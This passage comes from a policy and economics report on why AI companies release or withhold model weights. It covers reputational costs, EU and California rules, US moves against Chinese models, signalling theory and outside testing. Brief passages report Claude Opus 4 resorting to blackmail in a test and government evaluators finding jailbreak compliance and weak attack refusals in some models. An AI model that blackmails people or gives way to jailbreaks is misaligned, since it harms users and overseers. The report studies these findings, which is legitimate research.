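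The advantage disappeared when companies harmed the environment or treated workers unfairly. If the same holds for AI, people may forgive a start-up for a mediocre chatbot but not for a model that causes serious harm. A large company's mistakes also affect more people, so it may be reasonable to criticize it more harshly for the same fault.

### How the fear of criticism could change releases

Executives may act on the belief that the public treats their companies more harshly, even if it is only partly true. The release inequality can include this. Let R be the expected cost of criticism for releasing a model and W the expected cost of criticism for keeping it closed. The company should release when

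C + F + W > A + R

In the earlier example, C + F was $336 million and A was $300 million, so the company released its model. Suppose it now expects a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost it $1 billion in other business. R is then $50 million, so A + R is $350 million, and the company keeps the model closed if W is zero. If the scandal would cost only $100 million, R is $5 million and the company releases the model. With the $1 billion scandal, it still releases the model if it also expects to lose $20 million by disappointing developers, because C + F + W is then $356 million, slightly more than A + R.

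A company can reduce R by publishing only smaller models, which are usually less useful for serious misuse. Meta's return to open releases began with a small model, Muse Glimmer, although commercial reasons can also explain that choice. Small models pose a different risk to a company's reputation because they know less and make more factual mistakes. The Gemma model that invented the accusation against Blackburn was the smallest in its family.

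A company can also label a model as a tool for developers. Google said it had not intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). The label is useful if it prompts developers to test the model and connect it to reliable sources before they offer it to the public. But people who aren't developers can still download the model, and the label gave Google little political protection. Blackburn called the distinction between developers and consumers an admission that Google had released a model without safeguards it already knew how to build.

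Finally, criticism may lead a company to publish less. Taylor said that Galactica's team had wanted to share its model "warts and all", with four warnings about false output, so that people could see what it could do. Three months after withdrawing the Galactica demo, Meta limited access to LLaMA, which also meant that fewer people could publicise that model's mistakes. In 2019, EFF had similarly warned that other private laboratories might take OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-2 as permission to publish less of their own research.

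## How do laws and regulators affect the decision?

By December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had a general ban on publishing a model's weights. The EU exempts some open models from a little paperwork, and California requires the largest developers to publish safety information whether or not they release weights. Neither rule costs or saves a large company much compared with the profit from selling access. Stricter proposals could have affected the decision more, and companies lobbied hard against them in 2024 and 2026.

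### How a rule can tip the balance

A law can encourage open releases by exempting them from a duty that closed models must meet. It can discourage them by adding costs that only an open release creates. In the release inequality, let S be the legal cost a company saves through an exemption and L the extra legal cost of releasing openly. The company should release when

C + F + W + S > A + R + L

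In the first example, C + F was $336 million and A was $300 million, a difference of $36 million. If W and R are zero, the company would release the model even without an exemption that saves $2 million in paperwork. But if an open release adds a 2% chance of a $3 billion fine, L is $60 million and the company keeps the model closed.

Laws discourage open release most when they require something a developer can do only while it controls every copy, such as switching a model off. A developer can switch off a closed model within minutes but can't switch off copies of an open model that others have downloaded, so the rule works like a ban on open releases even if it never mentions them.

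### What the EU exempts

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission explains how it interprets the rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider's duties depend on whether the model is open and whether it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

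| Duty | Closed, no systemic risk | Open, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (foreign developers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
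| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the view that open models help research and that publishing the weights, with information about the model's design and use, already provides transparency. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects still apply.

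To qualify, the developer must let everyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The European Commission (2025) lists licence terms that lose the exemption:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model
- an extra licence for companies with more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A developer also loses the exemption for open models if it charges for the model, even if only businesses pay and academics use it for free. The same applies if the developer offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. The developer may still sell optional support or a premium version.

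This standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's. The developer does not have to publish its training code or details of its data beyond the summary. The developer may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

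The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The reason for the additional duties still applies to open models. Anyone can examine published weights, but publishing them does not show that the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities or reduced the risks. The preamble to the Act also notes that compliance may be harder to achieve after an open release, so the authorities have particular reason to want information beforehand.

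Two of Meta's models show how the rules apply.

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows all four freedoms. Meta would have had to train Glimmer on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, using a common estimate of training computation: six operations per weight for each token. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, so Glimmer is probably below the threshold, although later training and the computing used to generate training data can also count. If so, Meta can skip the documentation duties for Glimmer but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

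Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. If Meta's licence makes some developers pay or sign a separate agreement, as its terms imply, the model loses the exemption whatever its size. It may also exceed the threshold. It uses about 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token, so training it on 40 trillion tokens would be enough, and Meta had already trained one of its Llama 4 models on about that many. Constantin makes the same point about Muse Spark 1.3, because systemic risk is likely to apply to a frontier release.

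If Muse Spark Open poses systemic risk, Meta would gain nothing under this exemption by switching to Apache 2.0. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to loosen the licences of small models but not their strongest ones.

Customers who fine-tune a model face lighter rules. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A law firm that fine-tunes Muse Spark Open on its contracts would use far less than that. If a company did exceed the threshold, its modified model would also be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

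### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion. The EU began enforcing the model rules on schedule, but according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), it has postponed some of the Act's other rules, for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028.

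The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It put extra questions to developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers can show compliance more simply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign have to show it another way and can expect more questions. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code went beyond the Act.

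A withdrawal order would have much less effect on an open model than on a closed one. The Commission could make Meta stop distributing Muse Spark Open in Europe, but people would keep the copies they already had. A developer might still be fined for conduct before the release, such as inadequate testing.

### California's two bills

A safety law can threaten open releases without mentioning them. One example is Senate Bill 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. An early version required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and critics objected that nobody could do this to copies on other people's computers. Before the bill passed, its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, limited the requirement to copies that the developer controlled.

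The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from modified copies, unless someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the copy. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for copies it could not see or correct.

Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their uses were, so the veto was not simply a victory for open weights.

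A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

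The law has no exemption for open models, but it adds little to L because a developer can write its plan, test its model and publish its report without controlling anyone else's copy. The law also gives companies no reason to prefer an open release, since they must publish the same documents for a closed model.

### Federal policy

Federal rules have mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule exempted weights that were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, and its AI Action Plan in July encouraged open models.

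In August 2026, the White House adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the document, which the White House did not plan to publish, states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this could help Chinese developers. But because the review is voluntary, an American company would gain little by publishing its weights to avoid it.

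### The proposals to restrict Chinese models

US officials had considered restrictions on Chinese models for at least a year. One draft order would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. In June 2026, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

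On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions the same day.

The White House considered sanctions, the trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After technology companies objected strongly, officials turned to making American models more competitive. Lobbying may not be the only reason for the change, because industry officials also expected no tough measures before a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, in September. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted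 Chinese developers over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

The government did take one narrower step. On 20 October, it published a Department of Homeland Security order that requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order was dated 24 July, allows agencies to request exceptions, and does not cover national security systems.

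The department gave espionage as its main reason, warning that DeepSeek's technology could track users and send sensitive data to China (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). That concern applies most directly to DeepSeek's own app. But the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which could include an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American computers. Agencies may struggle to find these products because suppliers don't have to advertise which model they use.

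Private companies can still use DeepSeek, and the order does not name Alibaba or Moonshot. But China's commerce ministry described the order as a measure against Chinese AI companies in general and demanded that Washington revoke it, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Controls on computing power may affect future open releases more than this order does. The government cannot recall Kimi K3, but it can slow the development of later Kimi models by limiting access to chips. In November, the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese developers had been able to rent abroad. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten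 Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, while officials were debating the restrictions, technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Microsoft hosts the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only US frontier developer that had not signed.

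Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. In the post, Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models.

| | Signatories of the letter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What they concede | Developers lose control of released weights, and modified copies are hard to trace or reverse | Open models widen access and give customers more control, and those without dangerous capabilities are a "public good" |
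| What they ask for | No premature restrictions, more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data and testing tools, and narrow rules against unlawful copying | Tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models |
| What they could gain | More sales of chips and cloud computing, cheaper models, and less dependence on closed developers | Slower Chinese competitors, protection against copying, and tests that open competitors may find harder to pass |

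Both sides oppose a ban and want targeted rules against improper distillation, so they agree on more than they appeared to in their public argument. They disagree mainly about safety tests and about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

The proposals concerned Chinese models, but the signatories' letter does not mention China and presents open weights as a source of American leadership. A separate letter from nearly 200 start-ups called Chinese open models a critical resource for small companies that could not afford the prices of frontier models, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*.

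Amodei argues against a ban because it would not stop the people he worries about. The Chinese army could use a Chinese model regardless of American law, and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition but said this had never been his goal.

Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests needs a consequence for models that fail. For a foreign open model, the obvious one is to bar American companies from using it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes such a rule, making access to the American market conditional on passing. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, but Amodei's objection to a ban also applies here, because criminals could still download a model that had failed. He recognised that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hoped that China would cooperate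 at least against biological weapons.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic would benefit from the rules it requested, and the signatories have equally clear commercial interests. However, Anthropic's own models would have to pass the same tests, and it rejected the ban that would have protected it most directly.

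### An economic model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how a profit-seeking developer would respond to an exemption like the EU's. In the study, one company, the developer, builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A second company, the specialist, then pays to improve the AI model for a particular field, and the two share the revenue.

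A regulator sets a threshold, θ (theta), and a penalty, p. A developer whose openness is below θ must pay p, which can represent the cost of duties that open models are exempt from. Opening the model makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve and shifts the cost of running it to users. But the developer must document and release the model, and gives up revenue in exchange for indirect benefits such as a better reputation.

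The developer meets the threshold, instead of keeping the model closed, if

p ≥ θ(α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁)

α₀ is the AI model's performance before the specialist improves it and α₁ its performance afterwards. δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the indirect benefit of openness, and c is the cost of running the model, both per unit of performance. The right-hand side is what the developer loses by opening up. It grows with performance, so a better model requires a larger penalty.

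For example, suppose θ is 0.5, δ is 1, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01, and the specialist adds almost nothing, so α₁ equals α₀. To persuade a developer to open its model, the penalty has to be at least 0.92 if performance is 1 and at least 4.6 if performance is 5. With a penalty of 2, a developer whose model has a performance of 1 would open it, while one whose model has a performance of 5 would pay the penalty and keep it closed.

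Qiu and colleagues predict that a rule's effect depends on how well the original AI model performs. When the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves an open model much more and there is more revenue to share. When the model is better, the rule can help the specialist at the developer's expense. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so the rule costs money without producing openness. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the developer may not release the model in any form.

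The analysis leaves out competition between general-purpose developers and reduces openness to a single number. It also assumes that more openness and better performance are generally good, and does not include the safety risks of a release. It can therefore help predict how companies will respond to a rule, but it can't show whether a regulator should want more open models.

The model suggests that the AI Act has a weak effect on the decision to release weights. For a small AI model, p is roughly the cost of some documentation and a representative, which the developer avoids by releasing the weights openly. For an AI model with systemic risk, p is effectively zero because openness does not reduce the developer's duties at all, so the exemption gives no reason to release the weights.

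### Do companies open models to win lighter regulation?

Companies have lobbied for lighter regulation of open models. In 2023 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, joined Hugging Face and several non-profit groups in asking EU lawmakers to protect open-source AI development in the AI Act. Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Zuckerberg asked for favourable rules in his August 2026 essay. The New York Times reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta coordinated their response to the proposed restrictions in private messages and calls.

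According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei's denial, because a company can lobby for controls on chips and distillation without asking for a ban on models. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role and Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework.

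A company's lobbying over open models doesn't show why it released one. Nvidia and Microsoft profit when customers run anyone's open models, so they would oppose restrictions even if they published no weights. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before the EU had agreed on the final exemption for open-source models in its AI Act.

Meta's licences are stronger evidence against lighter regulation as a motive. Meta kept a user limit in its licences from Llama 2 through Llama 4, and under the Commission's guidelines a licence with a user limit doesn't qualify for the exemption. Meta could have dropped the limit, which affected only a handful of competitors, but it evidently valued the limit more than lighter regulation.

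Muse Glimmer fits the regulatory explanation better, since Meta chose a licence that qualifies for the exemption and the model is probably small enough to benefit. But competition with Alibaba could explain that choice equally well. A company that dropped its commercial terms soon after the July 2025 guidelines, without pressure from a competitor, would be better evidence that the exemption can change a release.

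## When does a release tell outsiders anything about a company's care for safety?

A release is evidence of a company's care for safety only if careful and careless companies release models at different rates. A careful company here means one that would delay or cancel a profitable release if its tests showed serious danger. Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a company would do this. Both kinds of company have the same commercial motives for publishing weights, so a release on its own is weak evidence. Published results from a demanding test, or an independent audit, can be much stronger evidence because a careless company would find them harder to produce than a careful one would.

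### Spence's job applicants

In economics, a signal is an action that reveals something hidden. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In its example, some workers produce 2 units and others produce 1, whether or not they study. An amount y of education costs the more productive workers y/2 in money, time and effort, and costs the others y.

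Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education costs a more productive worker 0.75, which leaves 1.25, more than the 1 they would earn without it. It costs a less productive worker 1.5, which would leave only 0.5. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer can recognise them. If the education cost everyone 0.75, both groups would study and the employer could not tell them apart.

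By the same reasoning, publishing weights can distinguish careful companies from careless ones if the careful ones lose less by it. But Spence also points out that a signal may reveal one ability without revealing another. A release may show that a company is confident in its model's performance, which users can measure within days, without showing that the company looked for dangers.

In Spence's model, employers also learn from experience, because they eventually see how productive each worker is. Outsiders get less feedback about safety. A careless company may release several models before one causes serious harm, so outsiders can keep believing it is careful.

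### Calculating the odds

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a release should change an outsider's opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(release | careful) / P(release | careless)

The prior and posterior odds are the outsider's odds that the company is careful, before and after learning of the release. P(release | careful) is the probability that a careful company releases its model's weights. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses the same rule and calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely in every case.

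In an invented example, 50 companies are careful about safety and 50 are careless, so the odds that any one of them is careful are 1 to 1 before it releases anything. If 60% of each group publish their weights, 30 careful and 30 careless companies do so. The odds for a company that releases are still 1 to 1, so outsiders learn nothing about its care for safety from the release.

Suppose that 40% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones release their weights, because careful companies sometimes find a danger and hold back. A careful company is then half as likely as a careless one to release. If 50 of 100 companies are careful, 20 careful companies and 40 careless ones release, so a release lowers the probability that a company is careful from 50% to 33%.

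A published safety test can reverse this result. Suppose 75% of careful companies that release weights also publish a demanding test, such as an attempt to retrain the model for harmful use, but only 15% of careless companies that release weights do.

| What the company does | Careful companies | Careless companies | Share that are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights and a demanding test | 15 | 6 | 71% |
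| Publishes weights without such a test | 5 | 34 | 13% |
| Keeps the weights private | 30 | 10 | 75% |

The test is informative here because few careless companies publish one. If 75% of them published one too, the odds would stay at 1 to 2. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. A test that measures only whether a model refuses obviously harmful requests takes little work to pass. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that release decisions should depend on "concrete, testable safety criteria" rather than on principles alone. Such criteria also make a test harder to fake, because outsiders can compare the result with a standard that the company did not choose after the test.

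### Is silence bad news?

When a company publishes no safety results, outsiders may suspect that the results were bad. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each worked out when this suspicion is justified.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines someone selling closed boxes of apples. The seller may stay silent about the number of apples but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

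Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. It requires that the salesman cannot lie, that communication is free, and that the buyer can tell when he is hiding something. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If people knew that a developer had run fifty tests and published ten in its model card, they could likewise assume that the other forty results were no better than the worst one published.

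In practice, AI companies often don't disclose safety results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that, among the developers it assessed, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked. If every reader had assumed the worst about the other developers, they would have had a strong reason to publish any good results they had.

A careful company with good safety results may still keep some of them private to protect its revenue or prevent misuse. A detailed safety report may reveal how the company trained its model or what the next one can do, which helps competitors. A list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards is useful to attackers as well as researchers. Suppose 80% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones withhold such details. An outsider who thought a company had a 50% chance of being careful should lower that estimate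 only to 47% when it withholds them. Companies may keep model weights private for the same reasons, so that choice is also ambiguous.

Companies may also fear that disclosing a problem will draw more criticism than saying nothing. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. Fortune (2025) suggested that such disclosures could make other developers less forthcoming. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a system card (its name for a detailed model card), saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

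Finally, a company may not have run the test. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but outsiders often don't know which dangers a developer has examined. Failing to look for a serious danger is careless, but it doesn't mean the danger exists.

Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers cannot check quality. A car maker that knows its cars are reliable can promise to pay for breakdowns at little cost. Similarly, a developer could accept liability for certain harms, and it would pay more if its model were dangerous.

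### Costly signals and cheap statements

Any company can say that it takes safety seriously. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, contrast such cheap talk with costly signals. These are statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down or breaks its word. They describe four kinds of cost:

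- Tying hands: a company promises publicly to test its models, and its reputation suffers if it does not.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the start, for example by building a large testing facility.
- Installment costs: it commits itself to paying later, for example for continued verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: it pays at the start but can recover the money through its later actions, as it might after investing in models that are easier to interpret.

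Two of their examples come from early 2023. OpenAI published GPT-4 with a system card that researchers found useful. But its launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had pressured competitors to hurry, and Google had created a fast track for its internal reviews. The three researchers concluded that the ChatGPT launch overshadowed the card as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They thought Anthropic had made its own commitment more credible by holding back its Claude chatbot until another company released a similar product, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue by waiting.

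An expensive action does not by itself show that a company cares about safety. By Spence's reasoning, a rich but careless company can also build a testing facility if the good publicity is worth the money. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may not see costs the way governments do, and that some signals are unintentional.

A promise constrains a company only if the company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. If a company can earn $300 million by breaking a safety promise and expects to lose $50 million from the damage to its reputation, outsiders shouldn't rely on the promise. Outsiders must also be able to tell when a company breaks its promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on whether their public behaviour matched promises from 2023. The scores were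 based only on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise in private could look the same as one that broke it.

Even a credible signal can become outdated. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "type shift" problem, in which a signal of today's intentions may be a poor guide to later ones because the people in charge may be replaced or change their minds. Companies have the same problem. Meta put new people in charge of its AI work in 2025, so its decisions about Llama are limited evidence of how carefully it handled Muse Spark.

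### Releasing the weights

The best argument that a release shows care is that it exposes the company to checks it cannot stop. After release, the developer can no longer cut off a critical researcher's access or change the model before others repeat a test. Tse and colleagues cite researchers who argue that openness reveals security flaws and bias sooner, and that evaluations become more credible when many developers review them. A company that expects bad results has more to fear from outside checks than one that has tested its model thoroughly.

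In the first example of the release inequality, the company gained $36 million more by publishing its model than by keeping it private. Suppose a scandal over a hidden flaw would cost $200 million, and that outsiders have a 5% chance of finding such a flaw in a careful company's model and a 40% chance in a careless company's. The expected cost is $10 million for the careful company, which still releases its model, and $80 million for the careless one, which does not. Outsiders could then reliably infer from a release that the company is careful.

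But commercial motives can easily outweigh the fear of exposure. If the gain from releasing the weights is $100 million instead of $36 million, both companies release them.

A release can even be a sign of less care. Suppose the gain is again $36 million, but the careless company has barely tested its model and wrongly estimates its chance of a scandal at 5%. It expects to come out $26 million ahead, so it releases the model. The careful company has to spend $30 million on tests before it can release responsibly. With the $10 million expected cost of a scandal, it would lose $4 million, so it keeps the model closed.

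The argument from exposure is most convincing when a company knows about its model's flaws, outsiders are likely to find them, and the company would suffer if they did. It is weaker for misuse that nobody can trace. If a criminal uses a private copy to plan an attack, the public may never learn which model was used.

### Withholding a dangerous model

A company that never publishes weights gives up nothing new by keeping another model's weights private, but it gives up potential revenue when it refuses to sell access. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged the model's cyber capabilities too advanced for a broad release. The company gave access to selected technology partners so they could strengthen their defences before others had similar models.

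OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. Altman runs a competitor, but his objection is reasonable, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. Anthropic's long system card was more specific than a press release would have been, but few outsiders could use the model to check its claims.

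In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a "Mythos-class" model. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that the new model passed sensitive cybersecurity requests to a less capable one, Claude Opus 4.8. A company might wait two months before a release because it is careful and wants to build such safeguards, or because it mainly wants publicity and is building up demand.

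Outsiders can also ask whether withholding a model would protect anyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) measures the delay separately for each group, accounting for whether attackers have a substitute and how many defenders get early access. Withholding hardly slows attackers who can download an equally capable model, so a company that withholds anyway is more likely to have a commercial motive. A careful company has a good reason to withhold if no substitute exists and defenders use the extra time.

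### Delaying for tests

The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that frontier models earn high margins for only a few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces that income. A careful company and a careless one lose the same amount per week, but the careless one values safety test results less, so it has less reason to wait for them.

A delay is useful evidence of a company's care for safety if the company had a finished product and chose to wait. Often it had other reasons, though. The product may not have worked well yet, or the company may not have had enough computers to serve customers. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) reported that the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger its release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. A delay at a government's request is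 weaker evidence of the company's own care.

That August, OpenAI paused some work on its own models after finding that the upcoming Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A pause might reassure investors worried about a scandal but alarm those who wanted fast growth.

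The difference between the two companies does not show which was more careful. OpenAI may have needed to pause because its model was more dangerous or its safeguards were weaker, even if both companies were equally careful. Outsiders would learn more from what each company tested during a delay and whether the results changed its plans. The same applies to open models, such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed in 2025 for more safety tests.

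### Accepting an outside audit

An audit comes closest to Spence's condition because a careless company is more likely to fail it. Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at 10% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones. A clean report is then three times as likely for a careful company (90% against 30%), so it would raise a 50% probability that a company is careful to 75%.

How much a clean audit report shows depends on who controls its publication. If a company can hire three auditors and publish only the best report, a careless company has about a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report, assuming the auditors' findings are independent. A careful company is almost certain to get one. Since a careful company is only about 1.5 times as likely to get a clean report, seeing one raises the probability that the company is careful from 50% to just 60%. Agreeing to an audit is therefore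 most informative when the company commits to publishing the result before it knows what the result is.

An audit can also help when a company has good reason to keep information secret. The auditor can examine confidential training methods or dangerous test results and publish a conclusion without revealing the details. This works only if the auditor can choose what to examine, since a company could otherwise limit the audit to the tests it expects to pass.

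The audit of an open model also has to happen while the company can still withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release, then releasing the model to progressively larger groups.

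## What can outsiders check once they have the weights?

Outsiders who have a model's weights can test how it behaves, study its internal workings and retrain it without the developer's help. They cannot learn from the weights what data the company used, what its own tests found or why it released the model. To find that out, they need access to the company's staff and records. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside evaluators such access while keeping the weights of their best models private.

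### Testing without permission

A closed developer can limit an evaluator's requests, close their account or forbid certain tests in its terms of service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore favours safe harbours, which are legal protections for independent evaluators. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the tests even if the developer objects.

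The US government has tested several Chinese models in this way. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. To check their set-up, they ran a science test and a mathematics test and reproduced Z.ai's published scores.

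Other claims held up less well. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at programming. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%.

Z.ai had published no results on cyberattacks or safeguards, so CAISI produced its own. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But no publicly known attack hijacked it while it worked as an agent.

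An earlier evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), found larger weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

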